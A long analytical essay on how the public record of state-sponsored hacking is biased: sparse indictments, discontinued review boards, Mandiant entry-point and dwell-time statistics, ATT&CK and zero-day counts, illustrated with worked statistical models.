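Prosecutors have brought three well-known rounds of charges over Chinese hacking. In 2014 they charged officers of a Chinese army unit, and in 2018 they charged alleged members of APT10, the group behind Cloud Hopper. Those charged in March 2025 included two employees of China's police ministry, eight i-Soon staff, and Yin and his associate Zhou Shuai. Prosecutors link Yin and Zhou to a group that Microsoft calls Silk Typhoon.

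| Charges | Alleged activity | Made public | Victims claimed | Victims named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army officers | 2006–2014 | 19 May 2014 | 6 | 6 |
| APT10 | 2006–2018 | 20 December 2018 | More than 45 in one campaign, and clients in at least 12 countries in another | No companies, but the Navy, two NASA centres and a federal laboratory |
| i-Soon | 2016–2023 | 5 March 2025 | No total in the announcement | Several government bodies, including four foreign ministries |
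| Yin and Zhou | June 2018–November 2020 | 5 March 2025 | 7 | None |

The time from the first alleged activity to publication ranges from nearly seven years for Yin and Zhou to about twelve for APT10. Similarly, the Justice Department's *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions* describes about 14 years of hacking by another group, APT31. Intruders stole thousands of emails from the aluminium company Alcoa in about June 2008, and the theft became public almost six years later. The first theft from "Victim A", an American technology and defence company, took place in June 2019 and became public more than five and a half years later.

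Part of the delay can come after prosecutors file charges. The indictment of Yin and Zhou has a 2023 case number, which suggests that a grand jury approved it more than a year before the department unsealed it. Prosecutors often keep charges sealed in the hope that the defendant will travel to a country that would arrest him. According to the department, Yin was still hacking in late 2024, when he took part in the Treasury intrusion. Other indictments may be sealed now, and no public dataset can include them.

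The 2014 charges are the only ones of the three to name every victim. The Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* identifies Westinghouse, SolarWorld, U.S. Steel, Allegheny Technologies, Alcoa and the United Steelworkers union. Several were already in trade disputes with Chinese competitors, so publicity may have suited them. All except SolarWorld had their headquarters in or near Pittsburgh, where the prosecutors worked. Prosecutors in a different office might have named different victims. The FBI's director, James Comey, said at the time that there were "many more victims". None of the six was a technology company as defined here.

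Later charges involve many technology companies but do not name them. The South China Morning Post's *APT10* reports that Christopher Wray, Comey's successor, said a list of APT10's victims would read like a who's who of the global economy. The public version of that list contains entries such as "three companies involved in communications technology". In the 2025 case against Yin and Zhou, three of the seven victims identified by letter are technology or communications companies. A researcher can learn their approximate size and where they kept their servers, but usually cannot check whether they disclosed the intrusion themselves.

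Official accounts of the same case can also differ. According to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Zhu Hua* (2018), APT10 broke into more than 45 "entities", a figure that includes government agencies. The department's press release instead gives more than 45 technology companies and lists the agencies separately. In the case of Yin and Zhou, the department dates the hacking back to 2013, while NCIS, the Navy's criminal investigation service, reports victims from 2011 onwards.

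It is also uncertain which names refer to the same hackers. The department lists UNC5221, the group that Mandiant blames for BRICKSTORM, as another name for Silk Typhoon, but Mandiant says in its BRICKSTORM report that Google does not currently treat them as the same group. A compiler who followed the department would merge two sets of intrusions that Google's analysts track separately.

### The end of the Cyber Safety Review Board

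Indictments give each victim a few pages at most. The US Cyber Safety Review Board could spend months on a single incident, and much of what the public knows about the Storm-0558 case comes from its report. But the board could not compel testimony, so it depended on companies willing to talk.

The Cyber Safety Review Board chose its subjects selectively. President Biden's 2021 order creating the board told it to begin with the SolarWinds operation, but its first report was on a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software. Its second was on Lapsus$, a loose group of extortionists that included teenagers. Of its three published reports, only the one on Storm-0558 examined a state's intrusion into a technology company.

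On 20 January 2025, the first day of the second Trump administration, the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees, including the board. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies, at the time, and the dismissed members published no findings about it. In mid-2025 Democratic senators were still asking the department to re-establish the board.

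In August 2025, agencies from the United States and a dozen other countries also issued a joint advisory on Salt Typhoon, which described the hackers' methods and named three Chinese companies that had supplied them. Unlike the board's review of Microsoft, such advisories do not examine what each victim did wrong or how long it took to notice the intrusion.

### Chinese accusations

China also makes official accusations, some of which concern technology companies. On 18 December 2024 CNCERT, the national cyber emergency centre, announced that it had dealt with two intrusions by a suspected American intelligence agency. It said that one had begun in August 2024 at an institute that designs advanced materials, where the intruders used a software-update server to infect more than 270 machines. The other had begun in May 2023 at a large company in smart energy and digital information, where the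 intruders exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server program, and then took control of more than 30 devices. CNCERT named neither victim.

The two delays were about four and 19 months, far shorter than in the American indictments. The announcement came soon after American officials had publicly blamed China for Salt Typhoon, so it may have been a reply.

CNCERT published technical reports on both cases in January 2025, listing internet addresses and describing the malware. It also said the intruders at the materials institute worked mostly from 10 a.m. to 8 p.m. U.S. Eastern time, Monday to Friday, and took American holidays off. Prosecutors used the same kind of evidence against APT10, noting that its members typically hacked during working hours in China. Working hours are weak evidence on their own, since an intruder can choose a schedule and many countries share a time zone.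 The APT10 indictment also ties named people to malicious domains and to an employer, although no court has tested those claims either. The Chinese reports do not identify an individual or an agency, and much of the activity they describe relied on rented servers and widely available tools.

Outside specialists have mostly been sceptical of Chinese claims. Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne argued in *China's Cyber Revenge* (2024) that Chinese accusations against the United States had often recycled leaked American documents and lacked the technical evidence that Western vendors usually publish. The two CNCERT reports came later and offer more detail than many of the claims he criticised. In April 2025 police in Harbin went further by naming three alleged employees of the US National Security Agency (NSA). They accused the three of attacking the Asian Winter Games and Chinese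 companies including Huawei, but did not say publicly how they had identified them.

An accusation can be true even when the public evidence for it is weak. In 2023 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into Huawei's servers since 2009. Its account is plausible mainly because leaked NSA documents describe an operation against the company. The American government, like the Chinese one, did not disclose its own operation. Researchers can use the Chinese announcements as leads to a kind of intrusion that Western official sources leave out, but they need independent evidence for each one before adding it to a dataset as an established case.

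### Why convictions favour insiders

All 19 defendants in the three rounds of American charges were out of reach when prosecutors announced the charges. Ferguson (2018) reported this about the two APT10 defendants in *Justice Department Ties 2 Chinese Nationals to Notorious APT10 Group*, and the Justice Department describes all 12 defendants from 2025 as at large. China does not extradite its citizens, so prosecutors have not had to prove the accusations to a jury, and the defence has had no chance to challenge them.

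An employee who steals from an office in California is much easier to arrest than a hacker abroad. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 he copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. He pasted the text into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Meanwhile he founded an AI company in China. Google questioned him about uploads in December 2023 and then found that a colleague had been scanning his badge at the door while he was in China. FBI agents searched his home in January 2024, shortly before he was due to fly to Beijing, and arrested him in March.

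In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, and prosecutors relied partly on Ding's application to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government. They did not have to prove that the Chinese state had sent him. Ding also had permission to open Google's files, so his case is not a state intrusion in the sense used here, although a list of Chinese technology theft would probably include it.

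Trade-secret law also limits which cases reach court. Prosecutors must show that the owner took reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and Ding's lawyers argued that thousands of Google employees could open the documents. A company with looser controls than Google's might have lost that argument, or decided not to risk a trial that would expose its security to public criticism.

The effect on the mix of convictions can be large. In an invented example, hackers abroad commit 90 thefts and employees commit 10. If the authorities can arrest and convict 1 percent of the hackers and half of the employees, they will convict about one hacker and five employees. Employees then account for 10 percent of the thefts but about 85 percent of the convictions. A security planner who relied on court verdicts would spend too much on watching staff and too little on keeping foreign hackers out.

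Some foreign agents reach court because they travel. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who recruited employees of aviation companies, went to Belgium in 2018 to meet one of them. Belgian police arrested him, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei at an airport in Milan. American prosecutors accuse him of hacking universities for the same ministry. They kept his indictment sealed from 2023 until after the arrest.

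## What the record says about how often each attack method is used

To keep foreign intelligence services out, a company needs to know how they usually get in. Security firms publish the percentage of intrusions that began with each initial access vector, the method an intruder first uses to get in, such as a software exploit, phishing or a stolen password. These percentages will be misleading if intruders who use one method are harder to catch than those who use another, even when every case is recorded accurately.

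### How a share becomes distorted

Suppose that method i accounts for a share pᵢ of all intrusions, and that πᵢ is its inclusion probability. Then

observed share of method i = pᵢπᵢ ÷ Σⱼ pⱼπⱼ

The numerator is the proportion of all intrusions that used the method and became public. The denominator adds up that proportion for every method, so the observed shares total 100 percent. The inputs in the following illustration are invented.

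| Illustration | Edge appliances | Phishing | Stolen passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share of intrusions | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Inclusion probability | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Public cases per 1,000 intrusions | 50 | 120 | 40 |
| Share of public cases | 24% | 57% | 19% |

Half of these intruders came in through edge appliances, but the public record makes phishing look more than twice as common.

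The public record reverses the ranking of two attack methods when the ratio of their inclusion probabilities, which favors the less common method, exceeds the ratio of their true shares, which favors the more common one. Edge appliances are 1.67 times as common as phishing here (50 ÷ 30), but phishing cases are four times as likely to become public, so phishing ranks above edge appliances in the record. Edge appliances are 2.5 times as common as stolen passwords (50 ÷ 20), and stolen-password cases are only twice as likely to become public, so stolen passwords still rank below edge appliances.

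A company can announce an intrusion without knowing how the intruder got in, and such a case is not counted under any method. For attack methods, the inclusion probability πᵢ is therefore the chance that the case becomes public multiplied by the chance that investigators then identify the entry point.

### Mandiant's figures for 2025

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* contains some of the most detailed statistics on entry points, drawn from more than 500,000 hours of the firm's incident-response work in 2025. Among the investigations in which Mandiant could identify the entry point, 32 percent began with an exploit, the most common method for the sixth year running. Voice phishing, in which the intruder phones an employee and talks them into giving access, came second at 11 percent.

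The figures vary greatly with the kind of case. The table shows the overall shares alongside those for ransomware and intrusions into cloud systems. A dash means Mandiant did not list the method separately.

| Entry point, 2025 | All cases | Ransomware | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 32% | 27% | 6% |
| Voice phishing | 11% | – | 23% |
| Prior compromise | 10% | 30% | – |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 10% | 16% |
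| Web compromise | 8% | 10% | – |
| Email phishing | 6% | – | 15% |
| Insider | 6% | – | 14% |
| Third-party compromise | 5% | – | 17% |
| Brute force (guessing passwords) | – | 20% | – |

Some of these categories are less informative than they look. "Prior compromise" means that the intruder used access that another group had already gained, so the category doesn't show how that first group got in. Most of the insiders were North Koreans who had taken jobs under false identities to earn money for their government. Others were employees or contractors whom criminals had bribed.

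The overall figures combine criminal and espionage cases, so readers can infer almost nothing from them about how spies get in. Mandiant classed 41 percent of the groups it encountered as financially motivated and 16 percent as espionage, and did not know the motive of 37 percent. These are shares of groups, and one group can be behind many cases. As an illustration, if espionage also made up 16 percent of cases, an overall exploit share of 32 percent could mean that spies used exploits in all of their cases and other attackers used them in 19 percent of theirs. It could also mean that spies never used exploits and other attackers used them in 38 percent of their cases.

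The sample is also smaller than 500,000 hours might suggest. SecurityWeek cautions that the statistics describe Mandiant's clients rather than attacks worldwide, and quotes the firm's explanation that it counts hours because one investigation can uncover several incidents. Mandiant's percentages for its clients' industries and for how long intruders stayed all match a total of 412 cases exactly, so that is probably the number it investigated. If Mandiant identified the entry point in about two thirds of them, the 6 percent for email phishing represents about 16 cases, and the 32 percent for exploits could be off by five or six points in either direction through chance alone.

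Regional figures are even less reliable. In Japan and the Asia-Pacific region, exploits fell from 64 percent of identified entry points in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025. The region's figures for how long intruders stayed are consistent with only 43 and 51 investigations in those years, so a single campaign against several clients could account for much of the change.

### Why BRICKSTORM mostly drops out

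The BRICKSTORM intruders stayed for 393 days on average, so the logs covering their entry were often gone by the time Yoder and colleagues investigated. The group also ran scripts designed to hide how it had entered. The investigators established that it had used a zero-day in at least one case. In several others, they found that the group had worked from edge appliances early in the intrusion, but they found no definitive evidence that it had exploited a flaw to get into them.

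Keeping logs longer would help only up to a point. Mandiant notes that many organisations keep logs for 90 days to save money, and that even 360 days would not cover the average BRICKSTORM intrusion. Detailed recordings from endpoint detection software are typically kept for seven to 30 days. Kutscher (2026), in a blog post accompanying the *M-Trends 2026* report, adds that network appliances have little built-in storage, which often leaves investigators with few traces.

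If a firm investigated ten long state intrusions that all began with an exploited appliance, but could prove this in only one, that case would count towards the exploit share and the other nine would be left out of the calculation. Other long intrusions lose their entry evidence in the same way. Because spies stay longer than most criminals, they are probably underrepresented among cases with a known entry point. If the missing spies tend to break in through edge appliances, as the BRICKSTORM evidence suggests, the published figures also understate how often states use exploits.

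Lost evidence can also put a case in the wrong category. According to Mandiant, "stolen credentials" typically covers incidents where the first sign of the intruder is a login with a valid password. The BRICKSTORM intruders probably captured passwords on an appliance and then used them elsewhere in the network. If the appliance's records were lost but the login records survived, an investigator might reasonably record the case as a stolen password, even though the intruder had first exploited a flaw.

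### How wrong the percentages could be

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* (2025) reports that the firm could not determine the entry point for 34 percent of the intrusions it investigated in 2024. Mandiant called this proportion considerable and said it pointed to possible weaknesses in companies' logging and detection.

The unidentified share sets limits on the true figure for each method. At one extreme, none of the unidentified cases involved the method, and at the other extreme, all of them did. If s is the method's share of the identified cases and u is the unidentified share, then

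lowest possible share = s × (1 − u)

highest possible share = s × (1 − u) + u

These are called worst-case bounds because they assume nothing about the cases without a known entry point. The 2024 rows below use the published 34 percent. The 2025 rows are illustrative and assume the same percentage.

| Entry point | Share of identified cases | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
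| 2024: exploit | 33% | 22% | 56% |
| 2024: stolen credentials | 16% | 11% | 45% |
| 2024: email phishing | 14% | 9% | 43% |
| 2025: exploit | 32% | 21% | 55% |
| 2025: voice phishing | 11% | 7% | 41% |
| 2025: stolen credentials | 9% | 6% | 40% |
| 2025: email phishing | 6% | 4% | 38% |

The ranges overlap, so without further assumptions the data do not prove that exploits were the most common entry point in either year. Stolen credentials could have overtaken exploits in 2024 only if they accounted for more than a third of the unidentified cases, even assuming exploits accounted for none. That is possible but not very likely, because the evidence from BRICKSTORM suggests that a good number of those cases began with exploits. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that exploits were the most common entry point among Mandiant's clients, but not that they accounted for a third of cases.

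Email phishing fell from 22 percent of identified cases in 2022 to 17 percent in 2023, 14 percent in 2024 and 6 percent in 2025. The worst-case ranges for 2024 and 2025 overlap almost completely, so they cannot confirm the latest drop on their own. But the whole decline could be an illusion only if phishing made up a growing share of the unidentified cases each year, and there is no obvious reason for that. Part of the latest drop may come from relabelling, because Mandiant refined its categories in the 2026 edition to separate emails from phone calls and other live conversations.

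These bounds apply only to intrusions that Mandiant investigated, and only if it classified the entry points it identified correctly. The range for all intrusions is far wider. Suppose, for illustration, that 8 percent of intrusions reach an investigator, who identifies the entry point in 66 percent of those and finds that 32 percent of the identified entry points were exploits. The true share of exploits among all intrusions could then be anywhere from 2 to 96 percent. Narrowing that range requires assumptions about the intrusions that nobody investigated.

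### Counting techniques with ATT&CK

Defenders also want to know what intruders do once they are inside, and many use ATT&CK, a catalogue maintained by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE. Each entry describes a technique, such as stealing passwords from a computer's memory, and lists examples of its use in real attacks. The number of examples does not reliably show how common a technique is.

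MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the catalogue draws mainly on publicly available threat intelligence and incident reports. A count of its examples is therefore a count of published descriptions, and it reflects vendors' preferences about what to publish. MITRE tries to include most threat reports but acknowledges that it "can only get to so much", so the catalogue also misses some publicly described techniques and groups.

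The catalogue's history may also bias it towards Windows techniques. MITRE started it in 2013 to document how state-linked and other advanced groups attacked Windows networks, for a project on detecting intruders with data from individual computers. It now covers cloud services, network devices and phones too. But Windows techniques have had the longest time to accumulate examples, and most detection software runs on Windows machines.

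The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group linked to MITRE, has tried to measure how often attackers use each technique by collecting sightings directly from security vendors. It warns that vendor data "introduces biases" and that its analysis is limited to what the vendors provided, though it expects a large dataset from a diverse set of providers to reduce some of the skew. Adding vendors helps when some detect what others miss, but it cannot correct for activity that they all miss, such as attacks on an appliance on which no vendor's software can run.

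Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compared 22 major industry sources and found that 36 percent of the techniques in the catalogue appeared in none of them. For sub-techniques, which are more specific versions of a technique, the figure was 85 percent. Attackers may rarely use some of these, defenders may have no way to see others, and a source may have recorded only the general technique. A company therefore should not assume that an unreported technique is unused.

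Mandiant found that intruders had removed evidence, for example by deleting files or clearing logs, in 24.8 percent of its 2025 investigations. Investigators can count a removal only if it left a trace, such as a gap in a log. The figure would therefore exclude any intruder who erased everything cleanly, so the true percentage is probably higher.

### Why zero-day counts are counts of detected zero-days

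Google publishes a yearly review of the zero-days that attackers have exploited, and Kutscher refers to their increasing use. But a zero-day can be counted only after somebody notices an attack, identifies the flaw used and establishes that the attack came before the fix.

One of the flaws that intruders exploited most often in Mandiant's 2025 investigations might easily have been missed. In September 2025, criminals emailed companies claiming to have stolen documents from their Oracle E-Business Suite, a program for running finance and other business operations. Mandiant investigated and found attempts to exploit the software from July and successful break-ins from August that may have used a zero-day. The criminals had revealed the break-ins themselves because they wanted to be paid, whereas a spy who used the same flaw to copy the same documents would not have emailed the companies.

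After a flaw becomes public, it is much easier to detect, and many more attackers start to use it. Mandiant saw one group exploit a flaw in Palo Alto Networks' firewall software before its disclosure on 12 April 2024, and more than a dozen within two weeks afterwards. A count of intrusions through that flaw will therefore consist mostly of attacks made after disclosure. The exploit share in Mandiant's statistics includes only flaws with an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities (a CVE number), so it leaves out flaws that nobody has reported.

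A rising count of zero-days can mean that attackers are using more of them or that defenders are finding a larger share. In an invented example, attackers use 40 zero-days in one year and investigators discover half, for a count of 20. The next year attackers use 30, a quarter fewer, but investigators discover 80 percent, so the count rises by a fifth to 24.

Figures for the time between the release of a fix and the first attack on a flaw need similar care. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, Google put the average at 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative figure means that exploitation began before the fix. Kutscher takes the latest number to mean that attackers routinely strike before a fix exists. The average alone cannot establish that, because a few zero-days exploited long before their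 fixes can outweigh many flaws first attacked afterward. If attackers exploited nine flaws ten days after the fix and one flaw 160 days before it, the average would also be −7. The average also leaves out every zero-day that nobody has discovered. Including them would push it further below zero, so better detection could lower it from one year to the next even if attackers had not changed.

### Whether the record favours sophisticated attacks or hides them

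Two of the patterns described so far seem to have opposite effects on how often sophisticated attacks appear in the public record. Vendors and journalists prefer intrusions that involve a zero-day or something else unusual, and governments have reason to expose expensive tools, so sophisticated attacks should be overrepresented. But the most skilled intruders are also the hardest to detect, which should lower their share of the record.

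Both can be true if the preference for publishing applies only to cases that somebody has already found. Intrusions by more sophisticated attackers are probably less likely to be detected but, once detected, more likely to be published. The next table multiplies the two probabilities, using invented numbers and assuming equally many intrusions at each level of sophistication.

| Illustration: attacker's sophistication | Detected | Published, if detected | Public | Share of public cases |
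|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 80% | 5% | 4% | 8% |
| Low | 70% | 15% | 10.5% | 21% |
| Medium | 50% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| High | 20% | 60% | 12% | 24% |
| Very high | 5% | 70% | 3.5% | 7% |

As attackers become more sophisticated, the chance that an intrusion becomes public rises at first, because the chance that a detected intrusion is published grows faster than the chance of detection shrinks. From very low to low sophistication, the chance of publication triples while the chance of detection falls by only an eighth. Near the top, the chance of publication can hardly grow while the chance of detection falls sharply, so an intrusion is less likely to become public. A reader of this record would see many fairly capable attackers, few crude ones and almost none of the most sophisticated.

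This pattern is an inference, and no study has measured the whole curve. The evidence for the rising part is stronger, since an interview with a vendor's researcher and an analysis of press coverage both suggest a preference for zero-days. The evidence for the falling part is mainly intrusions that almost went unnoticed. Mandiant writes that state espionage groups present "fewer and fewer opportunities for detection", but it can judge this only from the groups it has detected. No one knows where publicity peaks, and if detection fell slowly enough, there would be no peak.

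A sophisticated attacker may have expensive tools, such as a zero-day or custom malware, or may simply be careful. Expensive tools attract attention once someone finds them, while careful attackers are harder to find. A patient intruder who uses a stolen password and the victim's own software is unlikely to be detected and gives a vendor little to write about. Such intrusions are probably more under-represented than those that use a zero-day, even when the intelligence services behind them are equally capable. If so, the record exaggerates the importance of zero-days relative to stolen passwords in state espionage, at least among cases where investigators can tell which one the intruder used. However, the loss of evidence from edge appliances hides exploits, which biases the record in the opposite direction. The available data are not enough to determine which effect is larger.

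## What the record says about how long intruders stay

Security firms measure an intruder's stay as dwell time, the number of days between the first evidence of the intruder and the day someone detects them. A company that discovers a break-in can use typical dwell times to judge how far back to search and how much the intruder could have copied. Published figures vary widely. Half of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 had a dwell time of about two weeks or less, while the BRICKSTORM intruders stayed for more than a year on average.

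### Mandiant's figures since 2011

Mandiant reports the median, the middle value when cases are ordered from shortest to longest. The table shows these medians in days for selected years, with a dash where Mandiant gives no figure.

| Year | All cases | Victim found the intruder | Someone else told the victim | Share that victims found themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% |
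| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% |

In 2025, victims who found the intruder themselves took a median of 9 days to do so. The median was 25 days when the police, a security company or another outsider warned them, and 7 days when the intruder announced the break-in, usually with a ransom note. Espionage went undetected for a median of 122 days, or about four months, as did North Koreans who had taken jobs under false identities.

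The jump from 11 to 25 days in the fourth column, which Mandiant calls a significant increase, is partly an artefact, because the two numbers appear to cover different cases. A year earlier, Mandiant had reported a 2024 median of 26 days when an outside organisation warned the victim and 5 days when the intruders announced themselves. The 11 days for 2024 apparently combines both groups, while the 25 days for 2025 seems to leave out the second. If so, the median for outside warnings barely changed, from 26 days to 25.

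The 2026 report attributes the overall rise from 11 to 14 days largely to long-running espionage and the North Korean workers, which would mean that the mix of cases changed. Mandiant's summary of the report says it probably reflects attackers' growing skill at evading defences. The rise could also be due to chance. If the firm investigated 412 cases, as its percentages suggest, and they were a random sample, the margin of error would put the 2025 median between roughly 10 and 21 days.

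### Why an average can be so much longer than a median

A few very long stays can raise the average length a great deal, but they have little effect on the median, which is the length of the middle stay. For example, five hypothetical intrusions of 60, 120, 200, 385 and 1,200 days have an average of 393 days and a median of 200. If the longest had lasted 2,400 days, the average would be 633 days and the median would still be 200.

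Setting BRICKSTORM's 393-day average beside the overall median of 14 days therefore exaggerates the difference. Mandiant does not give an overall average, but its breakdown of the 2025 cases sets a lower limit:

| Dwell time | Share of 2025 cases |
|---|---|
| One week or less | 41.5% |
| 8 to 30 days | 20.1% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 26.7% |
| 6 months to 1 year | 5.6% |
| 1 to 5 years | 5.8% |
| 5 years or more | 0.2% |

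The average stay was certainly longer than about 45 days, which is three times the median. That minimum assumes every stay was the shortest length in its row of the table. Nearly half of the 45 days comes from the 5.8 percent of cases that lasted between one and five years, which would be about 24 of the 412.

The espionage median of 122 days is a fairer comparison for BRICKSTORM, although BRICKSTORM's figure is an average. If detection were equally likely on every day of a stay, the median would be about 69 percent of the average. BRICKSTORM's median would then be about 272 days, a little over twice the espionage figure.

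The BRICKSTORM average may also rest on few cases. Mandiant found the malware in 1.2 percent of its 2025 investigations, which would be about five of 412. The original 393-day figure dates from September 2025 and may cover a slightly different set of cases, but one unusually long stay could have raised it considerably. Other espionage groups have stayed for similar periods. Intrusions by an Iranian group, UNC1549, that Mandiant investigated in the Middle East, Europe and Africa lasted from months to around two years.

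### Ransom notes shorten the overall median

A ransomware gang has to reveal itself to get paid. In 2025, 44 percent of the ransomware victims in Mandiant's cases learned of the intrusion from the attacker, and the median dwell time for ransomware was 9 days. Many such cases in a year will lower the overall median, even if spies are staying as long as they did before.

The growing share of ransomware cases lowered the overall median considerably in 2020. Ransomware rose from 14 percent of Mandiant's investigations in 2019 to 25 percent in 2020, according to Urgent Communications' *Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate*, and the overall median fell from 56 to 24 days. SecurityWeek reports a 2020 median of 5 days for ransomware and 45 for everything else. Since ransomware cases are unusually short, the 2019 median without them was probably at least 56 days. The median for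 other intrusions therefore fell by perhaps 11 days or somewhat more, while the overall median fell by 32.

Regional figures for the same year also suggest that ransomware drove much of the fall. In the Americas, where more than 27 percent of cases involved ransomware, the median stay dropped from 60 to 17 days. It rose from 54 to 76 days in the Asia-Pacific region, where ransomware cases became less common, and from 54 to 66 days in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. A worldwide improvement in detection should have shortened stays in all three regions, unless attackers outside the Americas had become much stealthier.

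By 2025 ransomware made little difference to the overall median. It accounted for only 13 percent of cases, and 40.5 percent of the remaining cases came to light within a week, compared with 41.5 percent of all cases. Without ransomware, the median was probably about 16 days instead of 14. Ransomware therefore cannot explain why the overall median is so far below the espionage median. Most of the other cases are not espionage either, and many of them are short.

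### Lost logs hide the beginning of a stay

Investigators start counting from the earliest trace they can find. If a company keeps its logs for 90 days and no older evidence survives, investigators record a 400-day stay as 90 days.

With a constant daily chance of detection, the average recorded stay would be

recorded average = true average × (1 − e^(−log retention ÷ true average))

If intruders stayed 393 days on average and investigators had only 90-day logs, they would record an average of about 80 days. Logs kept for 360 days would raise that to about 236 days, which is still far too low. These figures are illustrations, and investigators often have other evidence. Yoder and colleagues recommend the User Access Log on Windows servers, which records connections from other machines and often goes back much further than the ordinary event logs. Backups can also contain old copies of malware.

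Such sources probably explain how Mandiant could measure BRICKSTORM stays of more than a year at companies with shorter logs. But the evidence of the first entry had often expired, so some of those intruders probably arrived before the earliest surviving trace. The 393-day average is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for the cases it covers. Intruders can also tamper with the evidence. Mandiant describes a suspected state group that altered timestamps on files it had touched and removed entries from Linux login records. The group remained undetected for several years at some victims.

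Lost logs have little effect on the overall median. If investigators record a 400-day stay as 90 days, it still counts as longer than the 14-day median, so the median does not change. Lost logs can affect the espionage median more. If more than half of the espionage victims had no evidence older than 90 days, the recorded median could not exceed 90 days, however long the spies had stayed. The recorded median is 122 days, so about half of the victims must have had evidence at least that old. Some of those stays may still have begun much earlier than the evidence shows.

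### Intruders who leave before anyone notices

Dwell-time figures omit undetected intrusions, which include both quick thefts and long stays. The effect of this omission on the average depends on how often intruders leave before anyone notices.

A competing-risks model can illustrate this. The name comes from medical statistics, where a patient who dies of one disease can no longer die of another. Here, an intrusion ends when someone detects it or when the intruder leaves without any evidence that will later give them away. Detection happens at a rate of λ per year and undetected departure at a rate of μ per year. A rate of 0.5 per year means that, on any given day, the chance is about 0.5 ÷ 365 for an intrusion that is still running. The model assumes that both rates are constant and the same for every intrusion. Then

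chance that an intrusion is still running after *t* years = e^(−(λ + μ)t)

share of intrusions ever detected = λ ÷ (λ + μ)

average dwell time of detected intrusions = 1 ÷ (λ + μ)

The departure rate appears in the last formula because departures remove many of the intrusions that would have taken longest to detect. If an intruder would have been caught after three years but leaves after one, the three-year stay never enters the average. The detected cases are therefore mostly ones where defenders found the intruder quickly.

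An average of 393 days is about 1.08 years, so λ + μ must be about 0.93 per year. That fixes the sum of the two rates but not how it divides between them. Each row of this illustration matches the BRICKSTORM average:

| Detection rate (λ) | Departure rate (μ) | Share ever detected | Average dwell time of detected cases | Average wait for detection if nobody left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.09 | 90% | 393 days | 437 days |
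| 0.465 | 0.465 | 50% | 393 days | 786 days |
| 0.09 | 0.84 | 10% | 393 days | 3,930 days |

For every 100 detected intrusions, there are about 11 undetected ones in the top row and about 900 in the bottom row, where defenders would need nearly 11 years on average to find an intruder who never left. A researcher could not tell the rows apart by collecting more dwell times, because the detected cases have the same average and spread in each row. The share lasting less than a month is the same across rows, as is the share lasting more than two years. The BRICKSTORM average is therefore compatible with almost any detection rate.

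Constant rates are a simplification. The chance of detection changes as logs expire and new detection rules appear, and investigators sometimes discover an intruder who has already left. More realistic rates would change the formulas, but researchers would still need evidence other than dwell times to work out how many intruders left undetected.

### When intrusions are becoming more common

A rise in the number of new intrusions can also make dwell times in the record look shorter than they are. An intruder caught this month after a year inside broke in a year ago. If fewer intrusions began then than now, long stays will be underrepresented among this month's discoveries, because many of the recent intrusions that will last a long time have not been discovered yet.

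Suppose that new intrusions increase by 50 percent every year. For every 100 that begin this month, about 67 began in the same month last year and 44 the year before. One-year stays therefore start out a third less common among current discoveries than they would be if the number of intrusions were steady, and two-year stays start out 56 percent less common. With the same constant rates as before, and a growth rate g equal to the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor,

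observed average dwell time = 1 ÷ (λ + μ + g)

If researchers followed every intrusion that began in a given year until someone detected it or the intruder left, they would find the true average duration of the detected ones. If that average were 393 days, λ + μ would be 0.93 per year. For growth of 50 percent a year, g is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, so the observed average would be 1 ÷ (0.93 + 0.41), or about 0.75 years (274 days).

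The same calculation can also estimate the true average from the observed one. If the observed average is 393 days and such intrusions had been growing by 50 percent a year, the true average would be about 697 days. If new intrusions were instead falling by a third each year, the error would reverse, and a true average of 393 days would appear as 697. It is unclear how fast BRICKSTORM-like intrusions have been growing, so researchers should not use any of these figures to correct Mandiant's number.

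The growth formula also assumes that the trend has continued for several years and that the mix of intrusions stays the same. If quick ransomware attacks become more common while espionage does not, the overall median will fall because ransomware makes up a larger share of the cases. A company correcting for growth would need to do so separately for each kind of intrusion.

Growth in new intrusions may well have exaggerated the fall in Mandiant's overall median, but it cannot explain most of it. Under these assumptions, a true median of 416 days could appear as 14 only if the number of new intrusions grew about 38-million-fold every year. The number would have had to triple every year to produce even the fall from 416 to 146 days between 2011 and 2015.

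### Whether detection has improved

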